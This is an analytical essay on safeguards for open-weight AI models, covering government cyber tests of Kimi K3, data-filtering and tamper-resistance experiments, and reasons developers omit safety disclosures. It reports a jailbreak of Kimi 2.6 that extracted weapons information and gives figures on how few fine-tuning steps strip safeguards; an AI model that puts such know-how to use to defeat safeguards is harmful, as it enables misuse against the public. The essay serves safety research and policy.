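UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their usual cyber tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted the model. They based their estimate of its overall cyber ability on ExploitBench alone, with 41 tasks. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's separate report on GLM-5.2 gives that model 21.4% on the same benchmark, so differences of a few points do not mean much. The most severe outcome in the test is running any code the attacker chooses on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this on any task, while the strongest closed models achieved it on an average of 20 tasks.

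The results of the 32-step simulated attack are less reassuring. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, against 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The best closed models finished it in six or seven out of ten. For misuse, the one success is arguably more informative than the average, because an attacker with the weights can keep trying for as long as they have the computing power. Real networks are harder to attack, however. The simulated network gave the model initial access, contained a deliberately included attack path, and raised no alarms. On a real network, nine failed attempts might well set off alarms and get the attacker caught.

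UK AISI and CAISI also report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits and attacks. They tested a hosted service, so the result shows that neither the model's training nor any filter on the server prevented the attempts. A refusal would have been harder to interpret, because it could have come from a filter rather than the model. No test of the service could show whether Moonshot had removed dangerous material from the training data, tried to make the model resist tampering, or done neither.

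The Moonshot claims that CBS News reports concern performance. The company admitted that Kimi K3 trailed the top models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but claimed "frontier-level performance" in some categories, including rebuilding software projects from scratch. Moonshot planned to release the weights eleven days after launching the service, which looks somewhat like staged deployment, but there is no sign that it used the interval for safety work. It later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Moonshot has not said publicly whether the government findings affected that decision.

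UK AISI had planned to test Kimi K3 again after its weights were released. The second test could have been more revealing because the institute could have modified the model. AISI's list of posts up to 26 October 2026 includes no such study, though it may have tested the model without publishing the results.

A developer that wants outsiders to find its mistakes needs at least to read their reports, and Moonshot's handling of an earlier model, Kimi 2.6, is not encouraging. Mindgard spent a week getting past the model's safeguards, using prompts and not fine-tuning, and got it to produce dangerous information about weapons and attacks. Mindgard has a commercial interest in such findings, and nobody seems to have checked how accurate the information was. CBS News reports that Mindgard told Moonshot and received no reply, and that Moonshot did not answer CBS either.

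### Has anyone repeated OpenAI's exercise?

OpenAI's way of arguing has spread to the developers of Beam, a more recent open-weight model. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), they conclude that Beam's knowledge of chemistry is comparable to that of other open models and stays at the level of publicly available science. They find no increase in the scale, sophistication or accessibility of harmful activity. They cite a third-party evaluation as well as their own, and take into account the practical barriers an attacker would face.

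Open models improved a great deal in the fifteen months between the gpt-oss and Beam reports, so Beam's comparison group is much stronger than gpt-oss's. A model can now be more dangerous and still be "no worse than other open models." That claim would be most convincing if the developers had fine-tuned Beam for harm before comparing it, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

The table below is a reading of the record for gpt-oss and four releases from 2026. It is less systematic than Casper and colleagues' audit and draws partly on press accounts, so "none found" does not mean the developer wrote nothing.

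| Release | Developer's disclosures | Which of the five categories they cover | Outside findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (OpenAI), August 2025 | Safety tests before and after harmful fine-tuning | Data curation, tampering evaluation | Reviewers recommended 22 changes to the method |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), June 2026 | Coding results, but none on cyber ability or safeguards | None found | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but no exploit tasks |
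| Kimi K3 (Moonshot), July 2026 | Performance claims | None found | Attempted attacks freely, and completed one simulated attack in ten tries |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai), August 2026 | Cyber scores, two-week delay of the weights | Staged deployment | Six to seven months behind closed models on cyber |
| Beam, November 2026 | Comparison of chemical risk with other open models | None found | Developers cite a third-party evaluation |

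No other developer is known to have published a tampering evaluation for any of these releases since gpt-oss. It is fairly safe to say that Z.ai published none for GLM-5.2, since it reported no safeguard results of any kind. Z.ai said it tested and strengthened GLM-5.3's safeguards during the delay. That work may have included harmful fine-tuning, but the accounts of the delay do not mention any. Of the four, Beam is the release for which the absence of a published evaluation is least certain.

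Cost is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A small developer could not match the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed an attacker would have, but removing a model's refusals is cheap and would still have been informative. Companies that can train a near-frontier model can afford to spend a little more on attacking it.

The outside tests have not filled the gap, because SaferAI and the two government institutes tested how these models behave with their safeguards in place. CAISI had GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers and could have fine-tuned them, but it chose to leave the built-in safeguards active.

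## Experiments on whether safeguards for open weights work

Of the five categories of safeguard, training data curation has the best experimental support. Removing dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models has kept them from learning it, and this effect has lasted through a good deal of harmful fine-tuning. Tamper-resistant training of finished models has mostly failed when outsiders tested it. Staged deployment and provenance work in simple forms, but their more ambitious forms are still impractical.

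### Filtering out dangerous biology

The most detailed public experiment is the one UK AISI ran with EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without dangerous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and read 550 billion tokens. (Casper also led the audit of sixteen models, with O'Brien as a co-author, so the two works are not independent.)

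The filter has two stages. The first searched every training document for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the training documents contained few enough of these terms to pass without further checks. In the second stage, a classifier trained partly on examples labelled by experts read the remaining 8% and decided which to discard. The keyword search might flag an article about hospital hygiene for mentioning pathogens several times, but the classifier should let it through. Because the classifier read so little of the data, it needed only about 0.83% of the computing power used to train the model.

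For most of the training data, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and discarded everything the keyword search caught, which was 8.42% of documents. They used the classifier in one version of the model, for the last 50 billion tokens, where it cut the share of documents removed from 9.36% to 4.96%. The classifier therefore classified nearly half of what the keywords caught as harmless. A company with customers in medicine would probably want to keep those documents.

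O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, whereas random guessing should score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder format in which the model cannot compare the options. The filtered models did no better than chance in the harder format, and their scores on general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension did not noticeably fall.

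They then fine-tuned the filtered models on the threat-related documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. (A step is one update of the weights, made after the model processes a batch of text.) The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models protected by the best methods applied after training. One of those methods, circuit breaking, disrupts a trained model's internal processing of harmful text. It lowered the multiple-choice scores slightly more than filtering did, but harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text soon undid it. The same fine-tuning did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models. An insurer that adapts a model to its claims files could therefore undo circuit breaking by accident, but probably not filtering.

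O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, and Casper and colleagues write that attacks of thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars. Data may be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material could be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

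The 10,000-step figure also comes from the people who built the filter. They point out that a better attack might recover more, and they have published the models so that anyone can test one.

### Harmful information in the prompt

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defences worked once the testers had both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model.

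This matters more now that models routinely search the web. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, a person can find it too, so the model adds little. This argument is only partly convincing, because a novice who finds a paper on viral genetics may not understand it, and language models are good at explaining difficult papers.

On the other hand, a model without knowledge of virology may be poor at choosing what to search for, as a human novice would be. Casper and colleagues think this is likely but know of no direct test in large models. Such a test would be valuable because the usefulness of filtering increasingly depends on how well a model can look up what was left out of its training.

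### Weaker results at OpenAI and Anthropic

Filtering the training data seemed to have little effect on gpt-oss's biology ability. OpenAI reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material that it had built for GPT-4o, and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which has similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. After training both models to stop refusing, they found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict.

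Casper and colleagues cite this as a case of ineffective filtering, but it is a weak test of filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* sense, which means removing the data rather than halving it. A model trained on half the documents about a subject can still learn most of it, because the documents repeat each other. The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of the GPT-4o filters, since o4-mini may have gone through similar ones. The two models presumably differ in other ways too, which could easily have hidden a small effect.

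Wallace and colleagues concluded that filtering had produced no easy gains. They also suggested, more hopefully, that if halving the biology data made so little difference, an attacker might gain little by adding more.

Anthropic's result lies between the other two. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Filtering lowered the score on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Anthropic describes this as a 33% reduction because random guessing would score 25%, and the score above that level fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on the harmless tests did not fall significantly.

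The reduction is real but hard to interpret because the unfiltered model knew so little. Both models scored well below the 46% that always choosing the longest answer would score on the biology questions. Filtering might have a larger effect on a model that would otherwise know more, or it might leave a stronger model with enough information to work out what was removed.

The most useful part of Anthropic's report may be its account of a filter that failed. Chen and colleagues compared several ways of detecting harmful documents. The most accurate on their test documents was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions about what to flag. But when they used it as a second check on a smaller classifier's choices, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on the harmful questions. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written,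 were too unlike real web pages. Other developers can learn from this not to choose a filter based on such a test.

### What the reports leave out

Each cell marked "not given" in the table below makes the three results harder to reconcile.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 6.9 billion weights | About 120 billion weights | "Medium" |
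| Data removed | 8.42% of pretraining documents | About half of several biology datasets; total not given | Not given |
| Computing cost of filtering | Under 1% of training | Not given | Not given |
| Comparison | Same model, unfiltered data | A different model | Same model, unfiltered data |
| Effect on harmful knowledge | Down to chance in the harder format | No clear effect | Score above chance down by a third |
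| Effect after harmful fine-tuning | Lasted up to 10,000 steps | Not tested separately | Not tested |

Filtering may have worked so much better in the first column than in the third because O'Brien and colleagues removed far more text, or because Anthropic's larger or better-trained model learned more from what was left. In the first case developers would need a stricter filter, and in the second they would need more research on large models. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the share of documents it removed and the size of the model.

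Data filtering is the clearest case of missing reporting slowing research. O'Brien and colleagues show that a developer can safely be open about its filtering. They published their code, their models and the share of data they removed, but withheld the removed documents.

Even with better reporting, OpenAI would have needed an otherwise identical model trained without the filter to measure the filter's effect on gpt-oss. Training one at full size would have been very expensive, but comparing two much smaller models, one trained with the filter and one without, would have been a reasonable substitute.

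### What the 2026 experiments change

Two later studies suggest that document filtering alone is less durable than it appeared in *Deep Ignorance*, and that it can be improved on. Both use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject the model should keep.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested filtering individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents. If a cookery article contains a paragraph on food poisoning, a token filter can hide that paragraph and keep the recipe, while a document filter has to keep or discard the whole article. At the largest size tested, 1.8 billion weights, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction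 was about one thirtieth.

To fine-tune the 1.8-billion-weight model back to the unfiltered model's level, an attacker needed 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after a standard unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance*, which also filtered whole documents, found a tenfold advantage. The two studies differ in subject, in the methods they compared with filtering and in how they measured recovery, and any of these differences could explain the gap.

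Rathi and Radford also tested whether a model can learn to refuse questions about a subject removed from its training data. The token-filtered model learned this better than the unfiltered model, refusing medical questions about twice as often. The document-filtered model did badly, refusing ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones. The token filtering result is useful because a developer would normally want a model to lack knowledge of weapons and also to refuse questions about them rather than guess.

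In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out the most medical fifth of the training text. At regular intervals during training, they also adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting the most medical of the removed documents. The table gives the amount of medical text an attacker needed to bring the model back to the unfiltered model's level, for their smallest and largest models.

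| Safeguard | 113 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering alone | 0.13 million tokens | 0.10 million tokens |
| Document filtering, then unlearning | 0.17 million tokens | 0.15 million tokens |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million tokens | 0.23 million tokens |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 million tokens | 2.09 million tokens |

The advantage of suppression over filtering alone grew from threefold to twentyfold, though Glarou and Jaggi used slightly different settings for the largest model. This is good early evidence for Casper and colleagues' suggestion that tamper-resistance methods might work better during pretraining than after it. The largest model lost a modest amount of ability in biology, mostly because of the filtering.

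These are tiny amounts of text in absolute terms. A hundred thousand tokens is about one novel, and two million is about twenty. At the batch size used in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering alone would have lasted three steps and suppression about 64, compared with the 10,000 steps in that paper.

The most likely reason for the difference is that the studies use different criteria for when a filter has failed. Glarou and Jaggi measure how much fine-tuning it takes for the model to predict medical papers as well as the unfiltered model does, and a model can make much of that progress by learning the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues test whether the model can answer specific questions, which is closer to what an attacker wants. The new figures therefore do not refute the old ones, but a developer that reports how much fine-tuning its filter withstood should also say how it decided that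 the filter had failed.

It is still unclear how well filtering works in large models. Rathi and Radford found that filtering set bigger models back further, but that bigger models also needed less fine-tuning to recover, relative to the computing power used to train them. Their largest model is less than one sixtieth the size of gpt-oss-120b. Neither study tested knowledge that is actually dangerous.

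### Why biology is easier to filter than cybersecurity

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish between knowledge and propensities. Scientific knowledge is precise, and a model learns it from a small part of its training data, so removing that part can keep the model from learning it. A propensity, such as a tendency to be abusive, doesn't depend on precise facts and can emerge from almost any text. This would explain why other researchers found that models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text.

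In dangerous biology, the step that makes a laboratory procedure work may appear in only a few dozen papers, and a model is unlikely to deduce it from general chemistry. Even so, the training data filter may have to be broad, because removing only niche scientific topics has not produced durable safeguards. A broad filter would also make the model less useful to legitimate biologists.

Developers of models trained on genetic sequences have also filtered their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Other researchers later improved some of the model's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on such genomes. As with gpt-oss, there is no unfiltered version to compare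 it with, so nobody can tell how much difference the filter had made.

Hacking depends much more on general skill. A model trained without any published exploits or hacking tutorials would still learn programming languages, how computers manage memory and how to debug, and from these it could probably work out many attacks. To prevent that, the developer would also have to remove much of the programming material from the training data, and few customers would want the resulting model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives coding as its example of this trade-off, because the same ability is commercially valuable and useful for cyber attacks.

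An attacker can also replace missing cyber knowledge more easily than missing biological knowledge. A computer can check within seconds whether an exploit works, so a model can be trained over thousands of attempts without human instruction. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws in a similar way. Checking a biological procedure requires a laboratory and often takes weeks. In many cyber attacks, the most important information is the target's code, which the attacker can put in the prompt.

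Filtering is the best-tested safeguard for open weights, but it seems least suited to preventing cyber misuse, an area where open models have recently become more dangerous. Casper and colleagues list cyber filtering as an open question, however, and a narrow filter might at least slow down novices.

### Tamper-resistant training, as claimed and as tested

Outside researchers have broken even the best tamper-resistant defences within several hundred fine-tuning steps, although the developers of these defences often claim resistance to thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues add that many defences fail within dozens of steps. UK AISI writes that dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current methods. Bengio and colleagues' safety report cites studies that reversed unlearning with fewer than 100 examples.

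Part of the gap may come from measuring some results in training steps and others in examples. One step usually uses several examples. In *Deep Ignorance* it used sixteen, so 300 steps would be 4,800 examples, which is not far from some of the inventors' claims. *TamperBench* (2026) describes both sides of the gap in steps, which makes it look wider. But the difference in units can't explain why a defence fails after fewer than 100 examples.

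A defence can pass all of its developers' tests and still fail against a new attack, even if the developers were careful and honest. Casper and colleagues note that researchers usually train a defence against a narrow class of attacks, and that small changes in an attacker's settings can greatly affect the result. The few defences that resist attacks for longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

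*TamperBench* attempts to standardise such tests. It applies nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, and finds that current defences added after pretraining are "largely unsuccessful". It also finds no simple rule for which models are naturally harder to tamper with. In one model family the version before post-training resisted tampering better, and in another the post-trained version did.

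Another idea is to teach a model false information about weapons, so that an attacker gets wrong answers. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the threat-related documents to include errors, then mixed the results into the training data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false documents often raised the model's scores on the real questions. They suspect that even wrong text about biology made the model better at guessing.

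Outsiders still need to attack the newer filtered and suppressed models too, since most of those results come from the methods' inventors.

### Tampering evaluations, staged deployment and provenance

Developers can already run tampering evaluations, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, but the results do not yet give firm assurances. Most evaluations test only fine-tuning, although people can modify a model in many other ways, and Casper and colleagues know of no toolkit that covers them all. An evaluation can show that a model is dangerous after tampering, but failing to find an attack that makes it dangerous does not prove that none exists.

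The simplest form of staged deployment needs no new technology, as Z.ai showed with GLM-5.3. Researchers have also proposed intermediate stages, in which users get part of a model or a locked copy. In one version, the developer keeps some of the model's layers on its own server. This slows the model down, because the user's computer has to contact the server for every token. In small models, attackers can also easily reconstruct the hidden part if it is small. It is not known how well this attack would work on large models.

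A developer could instead tie the model to secure hardware, which many users do not have, or release it in an encrypted form that works only with the developer's help. This encryption is practical for models with tens of millions of weights, but gpt-oss-120b is more than a thousand times larger.

Provenance methods have made more progress. Researchers can reconstruct a family tree of related models from their weights alone, and statistical tests can tell whether two models were trained independently. Watermarks are less dependable. Users can switch off watermarks that a program adds as the model writes, and watermarks built into the weights must survive modification without being easy to notice. UK AISI compares provenance methods to fingerprinting, which is useful even though a careful criminal can avoid leaving prints. It expects the main barrier to be getting sites such as Hugging Face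 to adopt them.

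## Three explanations for the missing mitigations

Casper and colleagues give three possible explanations for the gaps in developers' documentation. Developers may not use the safeguards, they may use them without reporting it, or effective methods may not exist yet.

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. If nobody has invented a defence, developers can't use it either. One developer may also skip a safeguard that another uses but doesn't report. If a developer builds a filter, drops it because it doesn't work, and leaves the attempt out of its report, all three explanations apply.

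Casper and colleagues do not choose between the explanations, and the answer probably differs from one safeguard to the next.

### What each explanation predicts

If non-use is the main explanation, developers should say they don't use the mitigations when asked directly, and their safety staff should be working on other things. Z.ai fits this description fairly well. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, it said that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release and had published no official safety framework. It reported a safety team of ten or more technical staff, who work on jailbreak prevention, safety classifiers and an online safety controller. Much of that work protects Z.ai's hosted service but doesn't prevent misuse by someone who has downloaded the weights.

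Model cards clearly omit a good deal of what developers do, and there is some evidence that the omissions include safeguards. Alibaba has a usage policy that its Qwen cards don't mention, and DeepSeek published safety tests after peer reviewers raised the subject. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open models, although Z.ai had published no safeguard results. Chae and colleagues say that many developers train on material generated by other models, or copy another model's preferences, but rarely disclose this in any standard way.

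However, the safeguards revealed this way are mostly usage policies, refusal training and tests of the unmodified model, none of which belong to the five categories. The main exception is a simple kind of data filtering, blocking websites known for adult or toxic content, which Casper and colleagues describe as common practice in dataset design. Yet they found no safety-related curation in the documentation of eight of their sixteen models. Some of those models' developers probably blocked such sites but did not think it worth mentioning.

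The most direct evidence of unreported use comes from Z.ai, then called Zhipu. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had trained their current frontier model to excel at dangerous tasks before releasing it, which amounts to a tampering evaluation. Zhipu chose the highest option, three or more high-risk domains, and listed biology, chemistry, cyber offence, persuasion and politics. It released GLM-4.5 soon afterwards, and Casper and colleagues found nothing about such tests in that model's documentation. Zhipu may have tested GLM-4.5 without reporting it, or tested only the earlier model.

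The survey answers are weak evidence, though. In 2025 Zhipu also said that it had published a safety framework and was putting it into practice, but a year later it said it had not published one. In 2026 it appears to have reported fine-tuning tests in at most two domains and to have named only deceptive alignment and autonomy, which concern a model's own behavior and have little to do with misuse. A company can easily cut back its testing within a year, but the two answers about the framework are hard to reconcile, so somebody at Zhipu probably answered the first survey too generously.

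If a safeguard is instead missing because no effective method exists, even the richest and most forthcoming developers should lack it, and published versions should fail when outsiders attack them. Tamper-resistant training fits this pattern well. OpenAI devoted a paper to tampering with gpt-oss, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists no tamper-resistant safeguards for the model. OpenAI would presumably have used a good defence if it had one. Outside tests have broken the published defences, and *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warns against relying too heavily on them "in their current state".

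Missing methods can't explain every gap. OpenAI has run a tampering evaluation and Z.ai has staged a release, so other developers could do both.

### How much silence reveals

A developer that doesn't mention a safeguard may still use it. Suppose 50 of 100 developers use a certain safeguard, and 60% of those 50 mention it. Then 30 developers use it and say so, 20 use it without saying so, and 50 don't use it. Of the 70 developers that don't mention the safeguard, 20 use it, so the chance that any one of them uses it is 20/70, or about 29%.

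Now suppose a reporting norm raises the share of developers using the safeguard who mention it to 95%. Of the 50 developers that use it, on average 47.5 say so and 2.5 don't. The chance that a silent developer uses the safeguard falls to 2.5/52.5, or about 5%. The norm hasn't made any developer safer, but a reader can now be fairly confident that a silent developer doesn't use the safeguard.

If a share *u* of developers use the safeguard and a share *m* of those mention it, the chance that a silent developer uses it is *u*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *um*). This chance depends heavily on how common the safeguard is, as the table shows for three assumed values of *u*.

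| Developers who use the safeguard | Silent developer has it if 60% of users mention it | Silent developer has it if 95% of users mention it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 29% | 5% |
| 90% | 78% | 31% |

A reporting norm helps most when use of a safeguard is neither rare nor nearly universal. If hardly any developers use it, readers can assume without a norm that a developer that doesn't mention it doesn't use it, and if nearly all do, the omission remains ambiguous even under a strong norm. All of these figures are based on the assumption that no developer claims a safeguard it lacks.

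By the same arithmetic, the audit of sixteen models can establish only a minimum rate of use for each safeguard, and estimating the true rate requires other evidence. Six of the ten language models came with some description of safety-related data curation, so *u* times *m* is 60% for that group. Six developers may have curated their data and all reported it, or all ten may have done so and four not reported it. For tampering evaluations the product is only 10%, so the true rate could be anywhere from 10% to 100%.

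### Why silence should not last, and why it does

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that silence of this kind should not last. They considered a seller who knows how good a product is, can prove it at no cost, and can stay silent but cannot lie. Buyers assume the worst about a silent seller because one with good news would share it. Every seller except the worst therefore does better by disclosing.

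For example, suppose five developers have safeguards that withstand 0, 100, 200, 300 and 400 steps of harmful fine-tuning, and customers prefer stronger safeguards. If nobody publishes a figure, customers assume the average, 200, so the developers with 300 and 400 gain by publishing. The average of the remaining three is 100, so the developer with 200 publishes too. That leaves an average of 50, so the developer with 100 also publishes. Customers can then work out that the remaining developer's figure is 0.

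This process, which economists call unraveling, stops early if publishing also hurts the developer. Suppose it hurts as much as losing 60 steps in customers' estimate. The developer with 100 steps would gain only 50 by publishing, so it stays silent, and customers can't tell it from the developer with 0. If publishing hurts as much as losing more than 200 steps, nobody publishes.

Open-weight developers face several kinds of costs, and other conditions of the argument also fail. One is that customers must react to what developers publish. Among popular models, popularity explains almost none of the variation in how fully model cards cover safety, and Chae and colleagues conclude that disclosure is not "demand-driven". Users may not care about safety, or they may care but not read the documentation. Either way, the developer gets no reward for writing it.

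Customers also have to agree on what counts as better. The thousands of altered models on Hugging Face show that some users want fewer safeguards. A vaccine company might reasonably avoid a model whose developer had removed virology from the training data. A developer that advertised a thorough filter could lose such customers, and a developer with a weak filter has no reason to correct customers' guesses about it.

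Another problem is that the 1981 argument needs claims that buyers can check. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that outsiders cannot verify whether companies carry out their safety frameworks or whether the frameworks work. The problem is worst for filtering, because the weights reveal so little about it. A developer that filters gains little by saying so if others can falsely claim the same without penalty.

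Finally, sellers have to know their own quality, and buyers have to know that sellers know it. Many developers have never run a tampering evaluation, so they have no result to hide. As long as that is true, a developer that got an alarming result can say nothing and be mistaken for one that never tested. This gives developers a reason not to run the evaluation. Under a norm that lets developers write "we did not test this", a developer with a bad result would have to publish it, lie, or leave a conspicuous gap.

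### Developers' motives, known and guessed

Developers' own statements about why they stay silent are rare, so most accounts of their motives are inference.

The lack of commercial reward is the most plausible motive. Casper and colleagues describe work on safeguards for open weights as a high-risk investment with limited reward, because any safeguard can withstand only limited tampering. They give no data for this. They also say that effective safeguards could spare open models a backlash. But every open developer would share that benefit, so it is a weak incentive for any one company.

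There is a little more direct evidence for competition and secrecy. Özcan and colleagues accept that developers may have legitimate reasons, such as competitive advantage and privacy, to withhold parts of a model. In 2025, Zhipu called even the size of its safety team confidential. It is hard to see how a rival could have used that number, and Zhipu disclosed it a year later, so withholding it looks more like a habit than a calculated decision.

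Zhipu also said in both years that it had an internal plan for keeping artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most kinds of work) under control. In 2025 it said it preferred not to release the plan because its models had not reached that level. In 2026 it said instead that the field was moving fast and the solutions were still very uncertain. The plan has little to do with the five categories, but this is one of the few cases in which an open-weight developer has explained why it withheld something. The 2026 reason points more to missing methods than to secrecy.

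One possible explanation is fear of lawsuits. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide cite the company's policy documents as evidence that it deliberately removed safety protocols. The case concerns a hosted chatbot and the allegations are disputed, but a cautious lawyer at any AI company might conclude that it should write down as little as possible about its safeguards. It is conjecture that open-weight developers reason this way.

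Meta's behaviour shows how hard it is to infer why a company has not published a safety assessment. Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta released its most advanced open models in 2025 without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, though the framework did not commit it to publishing one. Meta may have made the assessment and kept it private for legal or competitive reasons, or it may not have made one.

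Fear of helping attackers only partly explains what developers leave out of their safety reports. It is a reason to omit recipes, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but most developers omit far more.

Small safety teams explain some cases. xAI, which had released the weights of an older model, told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it had four technical safety staff. The academic group behind LLaDA-8B may have nobody who works mainly on misuse. But the audit also includes Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Alibaba, which could all afford a tampering evaluation.

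National rules, especially China's, also direct effort toward other concerns. According to *Beyond the Binary*, China's 2023 measures on generative AI focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Stanford's Graham Webster, cited by The Next Web, says Chinese rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. Companies do respond to such rules. The Future of Life Institute credits DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba with watermarking because a 2025 national standard requires labels on AI-generated content. But these labels are applied to the output, so a person running the weights privately can leave them off.

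Chinese companies have also made broader promises, much like the ones companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, to test for severe threats and be transparent about what frontier models can and cannot do (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A company could keep these promises without fine-tuning its model for harm. Chinese rules also can't explain why Microsoft and Google wrote so little.

### A judgement for each safeguard

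The table gives the explanation that best fits the evidence for each category. It covers the situation at the time of the October 2025 audit.

| Safeguard | Most likely explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training data curation | Unreported use for adult and toxic material, non-use for dangerous biology, missing methods for hacking | Low |
| Tamper-resistant training | Missing methods, which lead to non-use | High |
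| Tampering evaluations | Non-use, with perhaps some unreported use | Moderate |
| Staged deployment | Non-use | High |
| Model provenance | Missing methods for durable watermarks, with some unreported use possible | Low |

Curation is the hardest to judge because developers filter for different purposes. Methods for removing dangerous biology exist and take little computing power, at least in small models. A developer that had used one could have said so in a sentence and looked responsible, so those that don't mention it probably didn't use one. But that may have been a reasoned choice, given the weaker results at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nobody has worked out how to filter out hacking knowledge without ruining a model's ability to program.

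Developers of image and video models can't blame a lack of methods, because methods for removing child sexual abuse material from training data are comparatively mature. It is unclear whether the developers who don't mention these methods used them. Offenders' use of a model doesn't show that its training data was unfiltered, because offenders often fine-tune models first, which can restore what filtering removed.

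All the evidence indicates that developers had no dependable form of tamper-resistant training in 2025. Özcan and colleagues say it is far too early to dismiss such techniques, and they may be right about the future.

Tampering evaluations are different because a method for running them exists. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it ran no harmful fine-tuning tests on GPT-5.5 because it does not release that model's weights. By the same reasoning, a company that does release weights should run these tests. Outsiders could repeat them, so a reassuring result would be credible and worth publishing. Not reporting tampering tests is therefore more suspicious than not reporting filtering, and the best guess is that companies that report no tests ran none. Zhipu's 2025 survey answer is the main reason not to be more confident.

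Developers could hardly stage a release in secret, since people would notice a gap between the launch of the hosted service and the release of the weights, though they might miss a private preview for a few partners. Delaying the weights also requires no new technology. The remaining explanation is that developers don't stage their releases. The likely motive is that a delay gives rivals time to release something better, but this too is a guess.

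The empty provenance column makes the gap look larger than it is. Methods that trace a model's ancestry work on the finished weights, so investigators can use them without the developer's help, and the developer has nothing to report. Watermarks do require the developer's help, but Casper and colleagues cite tests in which they became undetectable after common modifications such as quantization, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. A developer that had planted a hidden watermark would also have a good reason not to disclose it, because people who know about a watermark are more likely to try to remove it.

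### Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

An audit with access to training records would do the most to show which explanation is correct. An auditor could read the filter's code, count the documents it removed, and look for abandoned training runs. There is hardly any other way to check whether a developer ran tampering evaluations, because testing a copy of a model leaves no trace in the released weights.

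Outside testers rarely get this kind of access. When the Future of Life Institute asked companies in 2026 how much technical access they had given outsiders, the highest answer option was direct access to the weights or the model's internal activity. Anyone can get that access to an open model, but the training records are harder to obtain. OpenAI set a modest precedent when it gave the reviewers of its gpt-oss study unpublished details of the data and training.

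Confidential surveys would be cheaper. A university could collect the answers and publish only totals. Existing surveys publish each company's answers under its name, which encourages flattering answers and discourages companies from taking part. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the latest survey. DeepSeek had not responded in 2025 either, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025).

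The questions would need to be specific, since Zhipu's changing answers show that a multiple-choice response establishes little. Useful questions would include what share of the data a developer removed, whether it tried a method and abandoned it, and why its report omitted the work. Answers to the last question would provide the missing evidence on motives. But with only a dozen or so major developers, even totals could reveal individual answers, and some companies would still refuse to take part.

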